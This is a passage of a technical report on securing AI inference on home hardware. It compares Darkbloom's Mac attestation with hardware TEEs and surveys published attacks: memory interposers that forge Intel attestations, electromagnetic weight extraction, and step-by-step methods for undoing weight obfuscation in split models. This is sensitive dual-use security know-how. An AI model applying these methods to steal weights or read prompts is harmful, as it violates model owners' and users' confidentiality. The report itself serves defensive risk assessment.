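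### From device management to App Attest

Between July and November, Darkbloom changed its evidence about each Mac and the claims it based on that evidence. The table compares Darkbloom's July documentation with its November pages.

| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence about a Mac | Secure Enclave signature and device management, plus an Apple device certificate for the higher grade | Apple App Attest and a Secure Enclave signature |
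| Repeated checks | Every five minutes | Every five minutes, plus an authorisation that expires |
| Encryption between user and Mac | "End-to-end" | Not end-to-end |
| Ways for the owner to read prompts | Only by probing memory chips | Restricted, but not cryptographically impossible |
| Public evidence | Signed statements and certificates | The coordinator's verdict |

Under the July design, hosts enrolled their Macs in device management, which employers use to configure and inspect staff computers remotely. The coordinator could then query macOS to check whether SIP, disk encryption and Secure Boot were on. This query did not go through Darkbloom's program, so a modified program could not fake the reply. For the higher grade of attestation, Apple also certified that the Mac was genuine.

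Darkbloom's weak point was how it identified the program. It compared a hash of the program with a list of approved versions, but a critic on Hacker News pointed out in April that the program reported its own hash, so a modified version could report the approved value. Defenders replied that if Apple vouches for the Mac and SIP is on, macOS will protect the program from the Mac's owner. The critic seems to have had the better argument, because SIP does not stop owners from writing a different program and running that instead.

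Darkbloom now requires new providers to use App Attest, Apple's service for verifying apps, which Apple extended from iPhones to Macs with macOS 27. Darkbloom's app holds a key on the Mac, and Apple attests that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app on genuine Apple hardware. The app uses the key to sign messages called assertions. Darkbloom's coordinator verifies a fresh assertion, checks that the program is an approved version and authorises the Mac for a limited time. A Mac whose authorisation has expired can stay connected but receives no public requests.

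This addresses the problem of the self-reported hash, since the evidence about the program now comes from Apple. But Apple designed App Attest to catch modified apps that send false data to a server, such as fake quiz results or cheats in a game, not to keep a user's data secret from the device's owner. An owner who finds a security hole in macOS could read the memory of a genuine app.

The change may also have removed a useful check. Darkbloom no longer uses device management, and its public records now give the status of SIP and Secure Boot "as signed by the provider". Darkbloom's *Trust levels* says that a challenge every five minutes confirms both settings again. A genuine program should report them accurately, but SIP helps keep the owner from tampering with that program, so relying on its report is partly circular. Apple might refuse to attest an app on a Mac with SIP off, which would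 solve the problem, but Darkbloom doesn't claim this.

The transition leaves it unclear whether every Mac serving public requests now uses App Attest. Darkbloom says in *Trust levels* that App Attest authorises all of them, but its attestation page says that Macs verified before the change may keep their old authorisation, which new Macs can't obtain. Each response has a label showing which method applied, so users can check.

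Darkbloom also lists the limits of attestation, which does not certify a Mac's reports about its chip and memory or guarantee that the program wipes its memory, so a prompt might remain there after the answer is finished. Attestation also does not prove that the Mac computed the answer correctly. Hosts keep all the revenue from inference during the public test, which gives them a reason to do less work than they are paid for. Running an approved program makes that harder but does not rule it out.

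### What an outsider can verify

In July, anyone could download the signed statements and certificates for every active Mac and check the certificates against Apple's published root, the key at the top of the chain. That let users confirm for themselves that Apple had vouched for a particular machine.

Users can no longer check Apple's evidence themselves, because Darkbloom publishes the coordinator's verdict on each Mac but withholds Apple's certificates and receipts. It has a reasonable privacy argument for withholding the older device certificates, which contain the Mac's serial number and another permanent identifier. But users then have to trust Eigen Labs' summary of the evidence. The labels on each response also come from the coordinator and aren't signed by Apple. If the coordinator were dishonest or compromised, it could send a request to an unverified machine and label that machine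 as verified.

Some answers also include an optional signature from the Mac. The signature can help a user confirm that the same machine answered two requests, but it does not show which model produced the text.

Independent scrutiny appears to be limited. In April, AI Beat quoted a notice in Darkbloom's code repository that the code "has not been audited". Darkbloom cites no independent audit on its November security pages and calls inference "experimental and under active development" in its product overview. The most detailed outside criticism is the Hacker News discussion, but the commenters, some of them anonymous, had only read the paper or inspected the software, and none reported trying to extract a prompt.

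The network was also small at that point. One commenter saw 78 providers online, and another ran the software for 15 minutes without receiving an inference request. Few attackers would have had much to gain, so a lack of known breaches would be weak evidence that the design is secure.

### Who can open the machine, and what is inside

An attacker at an XFRA home has to get past the enclosure without setting off an alarm, then defeat whatever protections the server has. A Darkbloom host already has the administrator's password and can open the case without anyone else knowing. SPAN is therefore better protected against an ordinary resident. But if someone does get inside an XFRA node, nothing in SPAN's public documents suggests that the data in memory is protected.

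The companies' own staff are a risk in both networks. SPAN manages its servers remotely, and Eigen Labs writes the software on the coordinator and the Macs. Darkbloom's program updates itself, which helps fix security holes quickly, but one malicious or faulty release could also reach most of the fleet.

Other customers may share the hardware too. SPAN plans to run several customers' workloads on its fleet. Darkbloom now offers its Macs for automated software tests and for sandboxes, which are virtual machines that customers or their AI agents can log in to and control. Hosts can choose to provide these services alongside inference, so a stranger might be running code on a Mac while it processes another user's prompt, with the virtual machine as the main barrier between them.

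The two networks differ most in what a thief could gain. The models on Darkbloom's home page, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, have public weights, but the selection changes and Darkbloom publishes no fixed list. In earlier documentation, Darkbloom listed the organisation that "released the model weights" for each model, which suggests that it expected to serve public models. Its security promises cover prompts and answers, and it does not claim to hide weights from the Mac's owner, so a company that put a secret model on the network would be relying on protections that Eigen Labs designed for another purpose.

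SPAN has not announced any such limit on what its customers can run. A cloud company that used XFRA for public models would face roughly the same risks to prompts as Darkbloom's users, though different people could exploit them. If it used XFRA for a secret model, it would be putting copies of the weights in side yards, and would need much more evidence than SPAN has published that someone who opened the box could not get the weights.

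## Laboratory attacks by someone who holds the machine

A company that wanted to run a secret model in people's homes could insist on servers with confidential computing, where the processor encrypts whatever it writes to memory. This protects well against an administrator who has only a password. But in 2025, two groups of researchers defeated it by opening the case and attaching devices, which cost less than 50 euros in one attack and less than $1,000 in another. Researchers have also tried to work out a model's weights from the electromagnetic signals a processor gives off, with much less success.

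### How encrypted memory leaks

A server keeps most of its data in memory chips on small boards that plug into slots near the processor. A memory interposer sits between one of these boards and its slot, where it can read or alter the traffic. A TEE encrypts this traffic, so the interposer captures only scrambled data, called ciphertext.

On current server chips, however, the encryption is deterministic. The ciphertext C depends only on a secret key K, the memory address A and the data P:

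C = E(K, A, P)

Nothing in this formula changes between writes, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Suppose a program writes to one address three times. The ciphertexts below are made up and much shorter than real ones.

| Write | Data | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a new random value each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7C19 | 7C19 |
| 2 | 1 | E4A2 | E4A2 |
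| 3 | 0 | 7C19 | 05DB |

With deterministic encryption, an observer can tell that the third write repeats the first. If the observer also knows that the program always starts by writing 0, then 7C19 means 0 at this address. The observer can collect such matches in a dictionary and use it to decode later writes without the key. If each encryption uses a new random value, the ciphertexts don't repeat, so the dictionary is useless.

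In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues trace this weakness to SGX's move from PCs to servers. Intel's older SGX for PCs had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. To protect up to 1 terabyte on servers, Intel switched to deterministic encryption and dropped the safeguards against altering memory or restoring old data.

A dictionary works only on data with few possible values, which Intel (2025) calls "low entropy data". Model weights are a poor target because the processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, each of which can hold eight 16-bit weights and has 2^128 possible values. The weights also stay the same while the model runs, so an observer would keep seeing the same ciphertext without learning what it stands for. Cryptographic keys are easier to attack because programs often process them a few bits at a time.

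### TEE.fail

Chuang and colleagues built an interposer for DDR5, the type of memory in recent servers. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, mostly by buying old equipment second-hand, and concluded that a hobbyist could do the same. They attacked Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 EPYC processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 to the list.

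The attacker needs control of the operating system as well as physical access. The interposer observes only one of the server's many memory channels, so the operating system has to place the data the attacker wants on that channel. TEEs are supposed to withstand a hostile operating system, so an attack that requires control of it still counts as a failure of the design. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the attack time at three minutes, presumably with the equipment already prepared.

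Intel's Provisioning Certification Key was the most valuable secret that Chuang and colleagues extracted. Each machine has its own, and Intel vouches for it. The key signs the machine's attestation keys, which in turn sign reports for both SGX and TDX. A small Intel program holds the Provisioning Certification Key. The program runs inside a TEE but uses the server's ordinary memory, so its encrypted data passes through the interposer.

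The signature method, ECDSA, uses a new secret number k for each signature. The program processes k in small pieces and uses each piece to look up an entry in a table. By recognising the ciphertexts of the entries, the researchers learned the pieces of k from a single signature. Anyone who knows k can then calculate the signing key d:

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

Here r and s make up the signature, h is a hash of the signed message and n is a public constant. The formula is textbook mathematics and is why k has to stay secret.

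The machine was fully up to date and Intel's system gave it the highest trust status, so a user checking its attestation would have had no warning. With the extracted key, Chuang and colleagues could create their own attestation keys and sign reports about any software on any computer, with or without a TEE.

They then used this to get around the protection on GPUs, by combining a forged attestation report for the processor with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. They tested this on two applications that used dstack, Phala Network's kit for running software under TDX. One application hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

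Chuang and colleagues' attack worked without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. Trusted software in the virtual machine has to confirm that the GPU described in the GPU report is the one doing the work. If the report on that software is false, a genuine GPU report proves only that a suitable GPU exists somewhere.

For the owner of a secret model, this is worse than a leak from encrypted memory. The report would pass the key service's checks, so the service would send the model's decryption key to an unprotected computer, where the attacker could copy the weights like any other file.

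On the AMD machine, Chuang and colleagues tested a newer protection called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory but does not hide the ciphertext from a device on the memory connection. They extracted signing keys, of the kind a customer's own software might use, from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists TEE.fail as having extracted attestation keys from both Intel's and AMD's systems, but Chuang and colleagues describe doing so only on Intel's.

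### WireTap and Battering RAM

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers on DDR4, the previous generation of memory. The interposers in both attacks only observe memory traffic. Battering RAM, which researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed independently, also targets DDR4, but its interposer interferes with the traffic.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
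|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the interposer does | Observes ciphertext | Redirects memory addresses | Observes ciphertext |
| Protection attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the attacker gains | Data with few possible values, including keys | On SGX, access to read and change protected memory | Keys, and through them forged Intel attestations |

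Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same memory cells. The processor protects one address, but the attacker reaches the same data through the other. According to Intel, this lets an attacker read and write anywhere in memory that SGX protects. Such an attacker does not need a dictionary and could also change a program's data, so the attack threatens the correctness of a model's answers as well as secrecy.

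KU Leuven says that the interposer cost less than 50 euros and that the attack leaves no trace. Battering RAM works despite the software fixes that Intel and AMD made for BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the same team with a similar effect. The university mentions maintenance staff in data centres as possible attackers, but a homeowner would have far more time alone with the machine.

These attacks apply only partly to the home networks described earlier. A resident with an XFRA server has physical access but would still need control of the operating system, which SPAN manages remotely. The owner of a gaming PC has both, but the PC doesn't support confidential virtual machines. The best-placed attacker is someone who buys a suitable server and enrols it in a network that accepts strangers' machines.

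### How one key can threaten a network

Many blockchain projects that use TEEs let any machine with a valid attestation join. An attacker can therefore buy one supported server, extract its key in a workshop and use it to enrol false nodes, without going near anyone else's home. Daniel Genkin, who worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail, described the underlying problem in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*: "We don't know where the hardware is."

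The damage depends on what each node receives. Chuang and colleagues studied Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps the data in its contracts private. Every validator, a computer that checks transactions, held the same master key inside SGX. The researchers extracted a different key from one node and used it to obtain the master key, which broke confidentiality for the whole network. Similarly, if every node held a full copy of a secret language model, a breach of one node would expose all the weights. A false node would see only the prompts the coordinator sent it, but an attacker might be able to run many false nodes with one stolen key.

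One remedy is to revoke the stolen key. Intel's keys belong to individual machines, so a key service can refuse one key without excluding the rest of the fleet. But someone first has to notice the theft, and checking signatures won't reveal it because a forged report has a valid one. A coordinator could look for the same machine identity on several nodes at once, or allow each identity only one node. However, a thief who wanted the weights would need to use the key only once.

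A stricter remedy is to accept only known machines. Intel suggests that owners identify which certificates belong to their machines, so that users can judge how physically secure the hardware is. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of processors in physically secure places. SPAN could record each server's identity before installing it, which would make keys from servers bought elsewhere useless. But the list would not protect against someone who extracts the key from a listed server in a side yard. In a network that recruits strangers' computers, the host may have had the machine for years before it is listed.

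Chuang and colleagues say some projects have started to check that the hardware is in a trusted data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) concerns this kind of check for confidential virtual machines. Such checks are a sensible defence against physical attacks, but they would exclude all home hardware.

### When updates cannot replace a stolen key

AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a firmware update would also replace the attestation key. Each chip contains a secret root seed. In simplified form, the chip derives a seed for each firmware version by applying a hash function H repeatedly, starting from the highest version number:

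S(255) = root seed, and S(v − 1) = H(S(v))

Firmware of version v receives only the seed S(v). Someone who steals that seed can compute the seeds for older versions but can't reverse the hash to get those for newer ones. A model owner who requires the latest firmware should therefore be safe from keys stolen through an old flaw.

This protection fails if an attacker gets the root seed. Shen and Qin (2026) describe doing so in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, on a server with an EPYC Milan processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They used an old flaw to run their own code on the small security processor inside the chip. AMD had blocked that code from reading the seed but not from writing to where it is stored, and write access was enough to work out the seed. They could then forge attestation reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released.

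The attack needed no interposer. Shen and Qin assumed an attacker who has administrative control of the server and can replace its firmware, which they replaced through the server's remote management system. A host who owns the server could do both. A remote intruder with enough access could also carry out the attack, so a locked enclosure would not be a complete defence.

AMD published a security notice about the first part of the attack in May 2026. Shen and Qin recommend closing the second part with hardware changes, including write protection for the seed. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan chips, and a model owner could respond by refusing that generation. An owner who relied on version numbers alone could wrongly trust a machine that only appears to have every update.

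### Replies from the chip makers

Intel says TEE.fail does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. It took the same view of WireTap and Battering RAM and declined to assign them a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against altered or replayed data. On fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, an optional integrity mode adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode is meant to detect changes to memory, and Intel does not claim that it stops an interposer that only observes.

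AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP was never meant to cover physical attacks.

NVIDIA's guidance for confidential GPUs also treats most physical attacks as out of scope. The company gave a similar reply to researchers who extracted weights from its small Jetson computers, telling users to follow guidelines that prevent physical access.

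These positions are consistent with what the companies had published before the attacks. Projects often made the mistake of using TEEs so that users would not have to trust whoever held the machine. Chuang and colleagues argue that server TEEs still relied on the operator for physical security, which those projects had no way to check.

Existing chips will probably remain vulnerable. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption on current processors through an update. In a poster for a 2026 security conference, the researchers say that encryption that avoids the problem and scales to server memory still needs further research, and they expect interposers to work for the foreseeable future.

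### Extracting weights from electromagnetic signals

Even perfect memory encryption would not stop a processor from leaking information through its power use and electromagnetic emissions, which vary slightly with the numbers it handles. This kind of leak is called a side channel.

A neural network adds up its results one product at a time. If x is an input, w a weight and z the running total, each step is

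z(new) = z(old) + w·x

An attacker who knows x and the old total can try every possible value of w. For each guess, the attacker calculates how many bits would change when the new total replaces the old one, and compares this prediction with a trace, which is a recording of the signal during one run. Over many runs with different inputs, the correct guess should match best. The attacker then moves on to the next weight.

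In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues applied this method to two NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras and robots. They targeted a version of EfficientNet, a network that classifies images. On the Jetson Nano, they extracted 9,564 parameters (weights and related numbers) from the first two layers, using up to 20 million traces collected over ten days. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they extracted 316 parameters from one layer, using up to 3 million traces.

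The complete network has millions of parameters, and Horvath and colleagues needed about six minutes to extract each 16-bit weight. At that rate, one million weights would take roughly 11 years on one machine, and one billion would take more than 11,000. An attacker can divide the work among many machines, and Horvath and colleagues consider a full extraction possible for a rich company or a state. They based this estimate on the early layers and did not carry out a full extraction.

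A later study, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the estimate by simulating attacks on whole networks. Three of the researchers had also worked on BarraCUDA. The earlier experiment used random weights and checked each one separately, assuming the attacker already had the right values for everything before it. When Qaiss and colleagues simulated those conditions with a similar amount of noise and 12.24 million traces, they recovered about 86% of the first layer's weights exactly. With a trained network, realistic inputs and errors that carried over from one weight to the next, they recovered 33.9% of the first layer and 1.74% of the second.

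They also tried an unrealistically easy version with no noise, in which the attacker wanted only a copy that performed as well as the original:

| Network | Layers | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

In experiments by Qaiss and colleagues, the number of traces needed grew exponentially with the number of layers. Deeper layers receive less varied inputs, which makes it harder to tell one possible weight from another, and rounding can make two different weights produce the same running total. The researchers conclude that their methods are unlikely to work on models the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 96 layers, and that better measuring equipment alone would probably not be enough.

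A partial copy can still be useful. When Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered and trained the rest, they needed less training data to match the original. They showed this on image classifiers, so it is unclear how much it would help someone copy a language model.

Other researchers have made the measurements more efficient. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) targeted Tensor Cores, the circuits in NVIDIA GPUs that do most of the arithmetic for language models. On a Jetson Orin Nano, the researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. They had to choose the network's inputs. An attacker cannot do this in the same way with a language model, because the model first converts each token to a fixed list of numbers.

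Horvath and colleagues also tested a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on an RTX 4090, a gaming card, with an antenna up to a metre away behind glass. Using 2 million traces, they tried to identify one weight in each of three matrices, assuming they already knew the seven weights before it. Among 5,106 possible values, the correct one ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. The signal therefore carries some information about the weights even at a distance, but the experiment fell far short of copying the model. They say that exploiting the signal is not yet practical.

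The most plausible target may be a public model with a small private addition. Companies often adapt a model with LoRA, which trains a relatively small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A thief would then need only the extra weights. None of these experiments extracted a complete set, but doing so would be a much smaller job than recovering a whole model.

### Other leaks from protected models

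Attackers can also look for model weights by observing how a TEE's memory behaves, which doesn't require an antenna. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracts weights through ciphertext side channels (patterns in encrypted memory). This is possible even though the weights stay the same, because the activations the model computes from them change.

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack that instead uses the order in which a protected network accesses memory. An activation function is one of the simple non-linear steps between a network's larger calculations. If the software takes a different path for different numbers, someone who controls the operating system may see which path it took and infer the weights. The attack needs fewer queries than older methods that rely only on a model's answers. Those methods needed around 100 queries per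 parameter for simple classifiers.

Developers can reduce this second kind of leak by writing software that accesses memory in the same pattern whatever the data. They already do this for encryption software but have paid less attention to it in neural network software. This technique would not stop an attacker who had forged an attestation and received the weights directly.

### What carries over to Macs

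None of the three interposer attacks involved Apple hardware. A Mac's memory is inside the processor package, so there is no slot where an attacker could insert a board like those used in the experiments. The attacker would have to reach much smaller connections inside the package without breaking the machine, which is harder but not necessarily impossible.

TEE.fail's method of forging an attestation doesn't carry over directly to Darkbloom either. It depended on an Intel program that used its signing key in a server's ordinary memory. Darkbloom relies on Apple's App Attest and on keys in the Secure Enclave, so an attacker would need a different way to extract or misuse those keys.

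Electromagnetic measurements could in principle work on a Mac. The BarraCUDA researchers expect their method to apply to other platforms once an attacker has studied how the software does its calculations. An attacker on Darkbloom would gain little from extracting model weights as long as those weights are public. Prompts would be more valuable, and the signal did vary with the model's input in the test on the gaming card. But the researchers found only a statistical difference between sets of inputs and did not recover any text.

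For a Darkbloom host, a flaw in macOS is probably a more practical way in than any of these attacks. App Attest relies on macOS to identify the app. If an owner could replace the app's executable while macOS still treated it as the original, the altered program might be able to use the genuine app's key and read prompts under a valid attestation. Apple could fix such a flaw with an update, whereas Intel can't fix the memory encryption in its current server chips that way. Darkbloom would also need a reliable way to refuse Macs that hadn't installed Apple's update.

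## Stealing weights when only part of the model is protected

On a phone or PC that has a TEE but no confidential GPU, the owner of a secret model can still try partial shielding, running some parts of the model inside the TEE and the rest on an unprotected processor. The host can read everything outside the TEE, so this works only if the exposed parts are not enough to rebuild the model. In software tests, some researchers have designed ways to split a model and others have tried to recover the weights, and the attacks have mostly succeeded so far.

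### Why designers split a model

One reason for protecting only part of a model is that the whole model may not fit in protected memory. Saini and colleagues report that SGX on PCs has around 128 megabytes of protected memory and TrustZone has 16 to 64. A single matrix from one layer of Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, takes up 224 megabytes in the number format that their protection scheme needs. Wang, Shi and colleagues fit whole models into TrustZone, but only with extensive re-engineering.

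The other reason is speed. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) says that running a whole model inside a TEE can make it about 50 times slower. The slowdown comes mainly from not using the GPU, not from encryption.

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that multiplying activations by weights takes about 66% of a language model's computation, multiplications that relate tokens to one another take about 25%, and non-linear steps take less than 8%. Designers would like to run all the multiplications on the GPU and keep only the non-linear steps in the TEE, but multiplying activations by weights uses the weights they want to hide.

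Some defenses keep a few layers, or the largest weights, inside the TEE and expose the others. Others run a public model on the GPU and keep only small private additions, called adapters, inside the TEE. A third approach, called weight obfuscation, puts every weight matrix on the GPU but first scrambles it with a secret transformation.

### Scrambling a matrix and undoing it

Suppose a layer has a two-by-two weight matrix W with the columns (3, 1) and (1, 2), and a token arrives with the activations x = (2, 1). The correct result is

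xW = (2·3 + 1·1, 2·1 + 1·2) = (7, 4).

To hide W, the TEE multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 3, which gives (6, 2) and (3, 6), and then swaps them. The GPU receives a matrix with the columns (3, 6) and (6, 2) and computes

(2·3 + 1·6, 2·6 + 1·2) = (12, 14).

The TEE swaps the two results to get (14, 12), then divides them by 2 and 3 to get (7, 4). The GPU has done the multiplication without receiving W.

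The TEE avoids more work as the matrix gets larger. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, as in the small language model BERT, the GPU does 589,824 multiplications per token and the TEE does only 768 divisions.

Adding a random number to every weight would be much stronger. If R is a matrix of random numbers, the GPU computes x(W + R) and the TEE subtracts xR. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, calculating xR takes as much work as calculating xW, so offloading the multiplication saves the TEE no work. Practical schemes therefore use transformations with enough structure to be undone with little computation, and attackers exploit that structure.

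### Five splits against an attacker with a public model

Designers of early splits often assumed that an attacker would start with only the exposed parts of the model. Zhang and colleagues also gave the attacker a public model. They reviewed 15 published systems, sorted ten of them into five types, and tested one system of each type on three image classifiers and four datasets.

The attacker first finds a public model with the same or an equivalent design. The attacker then copies the exposed weights into it, leaving public weights only where the original weights are protected. Finally, the attacker queries the protected model and trains the copy on its answers, using less than 1% as much data as the owner used for training.

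The table shows the accuracy of the stolen copies divided by the accuracy of copies made using only a public model and the protected model's answers. A value of 1 would mean that the exposed weights did not help the attacker.

| System | What stays inside the TEE | Relative accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03 |
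| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers; the others are scaled | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear steps; the other layers are scrambled | 4.28 |
| TEESlice, the researchers' own design | All weights trained on private data | 1.23 |

For one classifier, VGG16 on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, copies made by attacking the five earlier systems were 82–91% accurate, compared with 93% for an attacker with all the weights and 15% for one with only the model's answers. The researchers also recovered 95% of ShadowNet's scrambled weights. The copies helped them guess whether an image had been in the private training data, which could matter if the data were medical scans or photographs of customers.

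Putting more of the model inside the TEE would help, but it would remove most of the benefit of splitting the model. To make theft no more effective than copying the model from its answers, the TEE would have needed to do 82–95% of the computation on average, depending on the type of split. The share also varied widely between models and datasets, so a designer could not choose a safe setting without running the attacks.

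Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to training the whole model on private data before deciding what to hide, because by then private information has spread through all the layers. TEESlice reverses this order. The owner leaves a public model unchanged, trains small extra parts called slices on the private data, and removes the slices that contribute least. The remaining slices run in the TEE, while the computationally heavy layers of the public model run on the GPU. The TEE also masks the activations it sends out, since an attacker might otherwise work out a slice from its inputs and outputs.

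TEESlice needed to run only about 5% of the computation inside the TEE, with almost no loss of accuracy. On a desktop PC with SGX and a GTX 1080 gaming card, it ran 6 to 47 times as fast as a model entirely inside SGX. One of the classifiers, ResNet18, was still about 4 to 6 times faster without protection than with TEESlice. The approach seems sound for an owner willing to build on a public model, but it cannot be added to an existing secret model.

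### How a public base model undoes the scrambling

Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so companies often start with a public one and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly.

In the two-by-two example, suppose the public model's columns were (3.1, 1.0) and (0.9, 2.1) before the company fine-tuned them into (3, 1) and (1, 2). The attacker sees the scrambled columns (3, 6) and (6, 2). Scaling has changed their lengths and swapping has changed their order, but each still points in its original direction. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for two columns that point the same way, reveals the match:

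| Scrambled column | Similarity to public column (3.1, 1.0) | Similarity to public column (0.9, 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 6) | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| (6, 2) | 1.000 | 0.66 |

The attacker swaps the columns back and shrinks each one to the length of its public counterpart. The resulting columns, (3.09, 1.03) and (1.02, 2.04), are close to those of the secret matrix, and a little training can correct their lengths.

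ArrowMatch, the attack in *Game of Arrows*, works this way. Wang, Dong and colleagues tried it on five obfuscation schemes that protected models such as BERT, GPT-2 and an image classifier. The stolen copies were 1.67 times as accurate as copies made from the model's answers alone, compared with 1.70 times when there was no protection.

They proposed a fix called ArrowCloak. Before shuffling the columns, the TEE adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each, which changes their directions. The TEE needs only one extra product, between the activations and that vector, to correct the GPU's result. ArrowCloak stopped ArrowMatch almost completely and ran 2.83 times as fast as a model entirely inside SGX.

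Xiong, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *LoRO*, having also found that earlier schemes were vulnerable to an attacker with prior knowledge. LoRO changes every weight by adding a mask, a matrix of secret numbers that the TEE builds from a few vectors. In their tests, stolen copies reached 0.94 times the baseline accuracy, compared with at least 3.37 times for earlier schemes. The average response took 1.49 times as long as normal, compared with 112 times for a model entirely inside the TEE.

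### Attacks on the repairs

Both repairs failed in 2026. In August, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* by looking at all the columns of a matrix together. ArrowCloak adds a multiple of the same vector to every column, so singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, can find the direction the columns share. The attacker then removes that direction and matches what is left to the public model.

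The attack needs only the public model and the scrambled weights, not queries or training data, so the protected model does not have to be running. Across six combinations of model and task, Liu and colleagues correctly matched at least 99.92% of the columns. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94–99.5% of test inputs.

Using more secret vectors weakened the attack but didn't stop it. With 64 vectors, the rebuilt BERT model agreed with the original on 95.5% of inputs, and with 512 vectors on only 48%. Even with 512, the attacker still worked out the order of 99.98% of the columns. Each extra vector also adds to the TEE's computation.

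ArrowCloak's designers also argued that recovering the weights amounted to solving Learning with Errors, a problem that much modern cryptography relies on because nobody knows an efficient way to solve it. Liu and colleagues found that the argument ran in the wrong direction. The designers would have had to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Instead, they rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to resemble that problem, which does not prove that the equation is hard to solve. The rewritten equation also had a scaling error, and its numbers lacked the randomness that Learning with Errors requires.

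In September, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, a broader attack. They showed that the published schemes they studied were all special cases of one formula:

scrambled W = (W + S + L) · D · Π

Here S changes a few individual weights, L is a mask built from a few secret vectors, D scales the columns, and Π changes their order. None of these hides the directions of the columns well, because S leaves most weights unchanged, L affects only a few dimensions out of hundreds, and D and Π don't affect direction.

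Some schemes regularly change their secret keys to limit what an attacker can learn, but Collapse shows that changing them more often can make a scheme easier to break. Each change gives the attacker another scrambled version of the same weights. By comparing at least four versions, the attacker can tell which columns correspond and which part belongs to the mask. The attacker then compares the remainder with the public model and trains the resulting copy on a small amount of data.

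Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on four models with 86 million to 1.5 billion weights, in ten combinations of model and task:

| Protection | Average accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|
| NNSplitter (changes a few weights) | 90.5% |
| LoRO (adds a mask) | 90.6% |
| TSQP (scales columns) | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard (reorders columns) | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak (mask, scaling and reordering) | 90.3% |
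| All four operations together | 90.0% |
| No protection | 91.1% |
| No access to the weights, answers only | 62.5% |

The researchers ran each test once, on classification tasks with fairly small models. They tested only how each scheme scrambles its weights, not any other safeguards. Still, the results were so consistent that a model owner should assume these schemes would fail if a public base model exists.

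### Secret noise that repeats

The attack by Saini and colleagues targets the random noise that some designs use to hide activations. It does not need a related public model, so an attacker can also use it against a company that trained its model from scratch.

In these designs, the TEE adds a random vector m to the activations x, the GPU computes (x + m)W, and the TEE subtracts mW. If m is new each time, an observer learns nothing about x. But computing mW is the same kind of work that the design was meant to move out of the TEE. For Llama 3 8B and a 128-token prompt, Saini and colleagues measured a 187-second wait for the first token.

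Designers can save time by preparing a few noise vectors in advance, for example ten, along with their products with W. For each new calculation, the TEE mixes the vectors in random proportions and mixes their products in the same proportions. This reduced the wait to 3.61 seconds. However, all the noise then lies in a ten-dimensional space, while the activations at that point in the model have 14,336 dimensions.

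The attacker controls what the GPU returns to the TEE and can use this to choose the TEE's next input. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker feeds in zeros a little more than ten times, so that the TEE sends back nothing but noise. These samples are enough to calculate a filter that removes any noise the TEE can produce.
2. The attacker then feeds in a vector with a 1 in the first position and zeros everywhere else. After filtering, the output shows where the TEE's secret reordering has moved that position.
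3. The attacker does the same for every other position until the whole order is known, which unlocks the scrambled weights.

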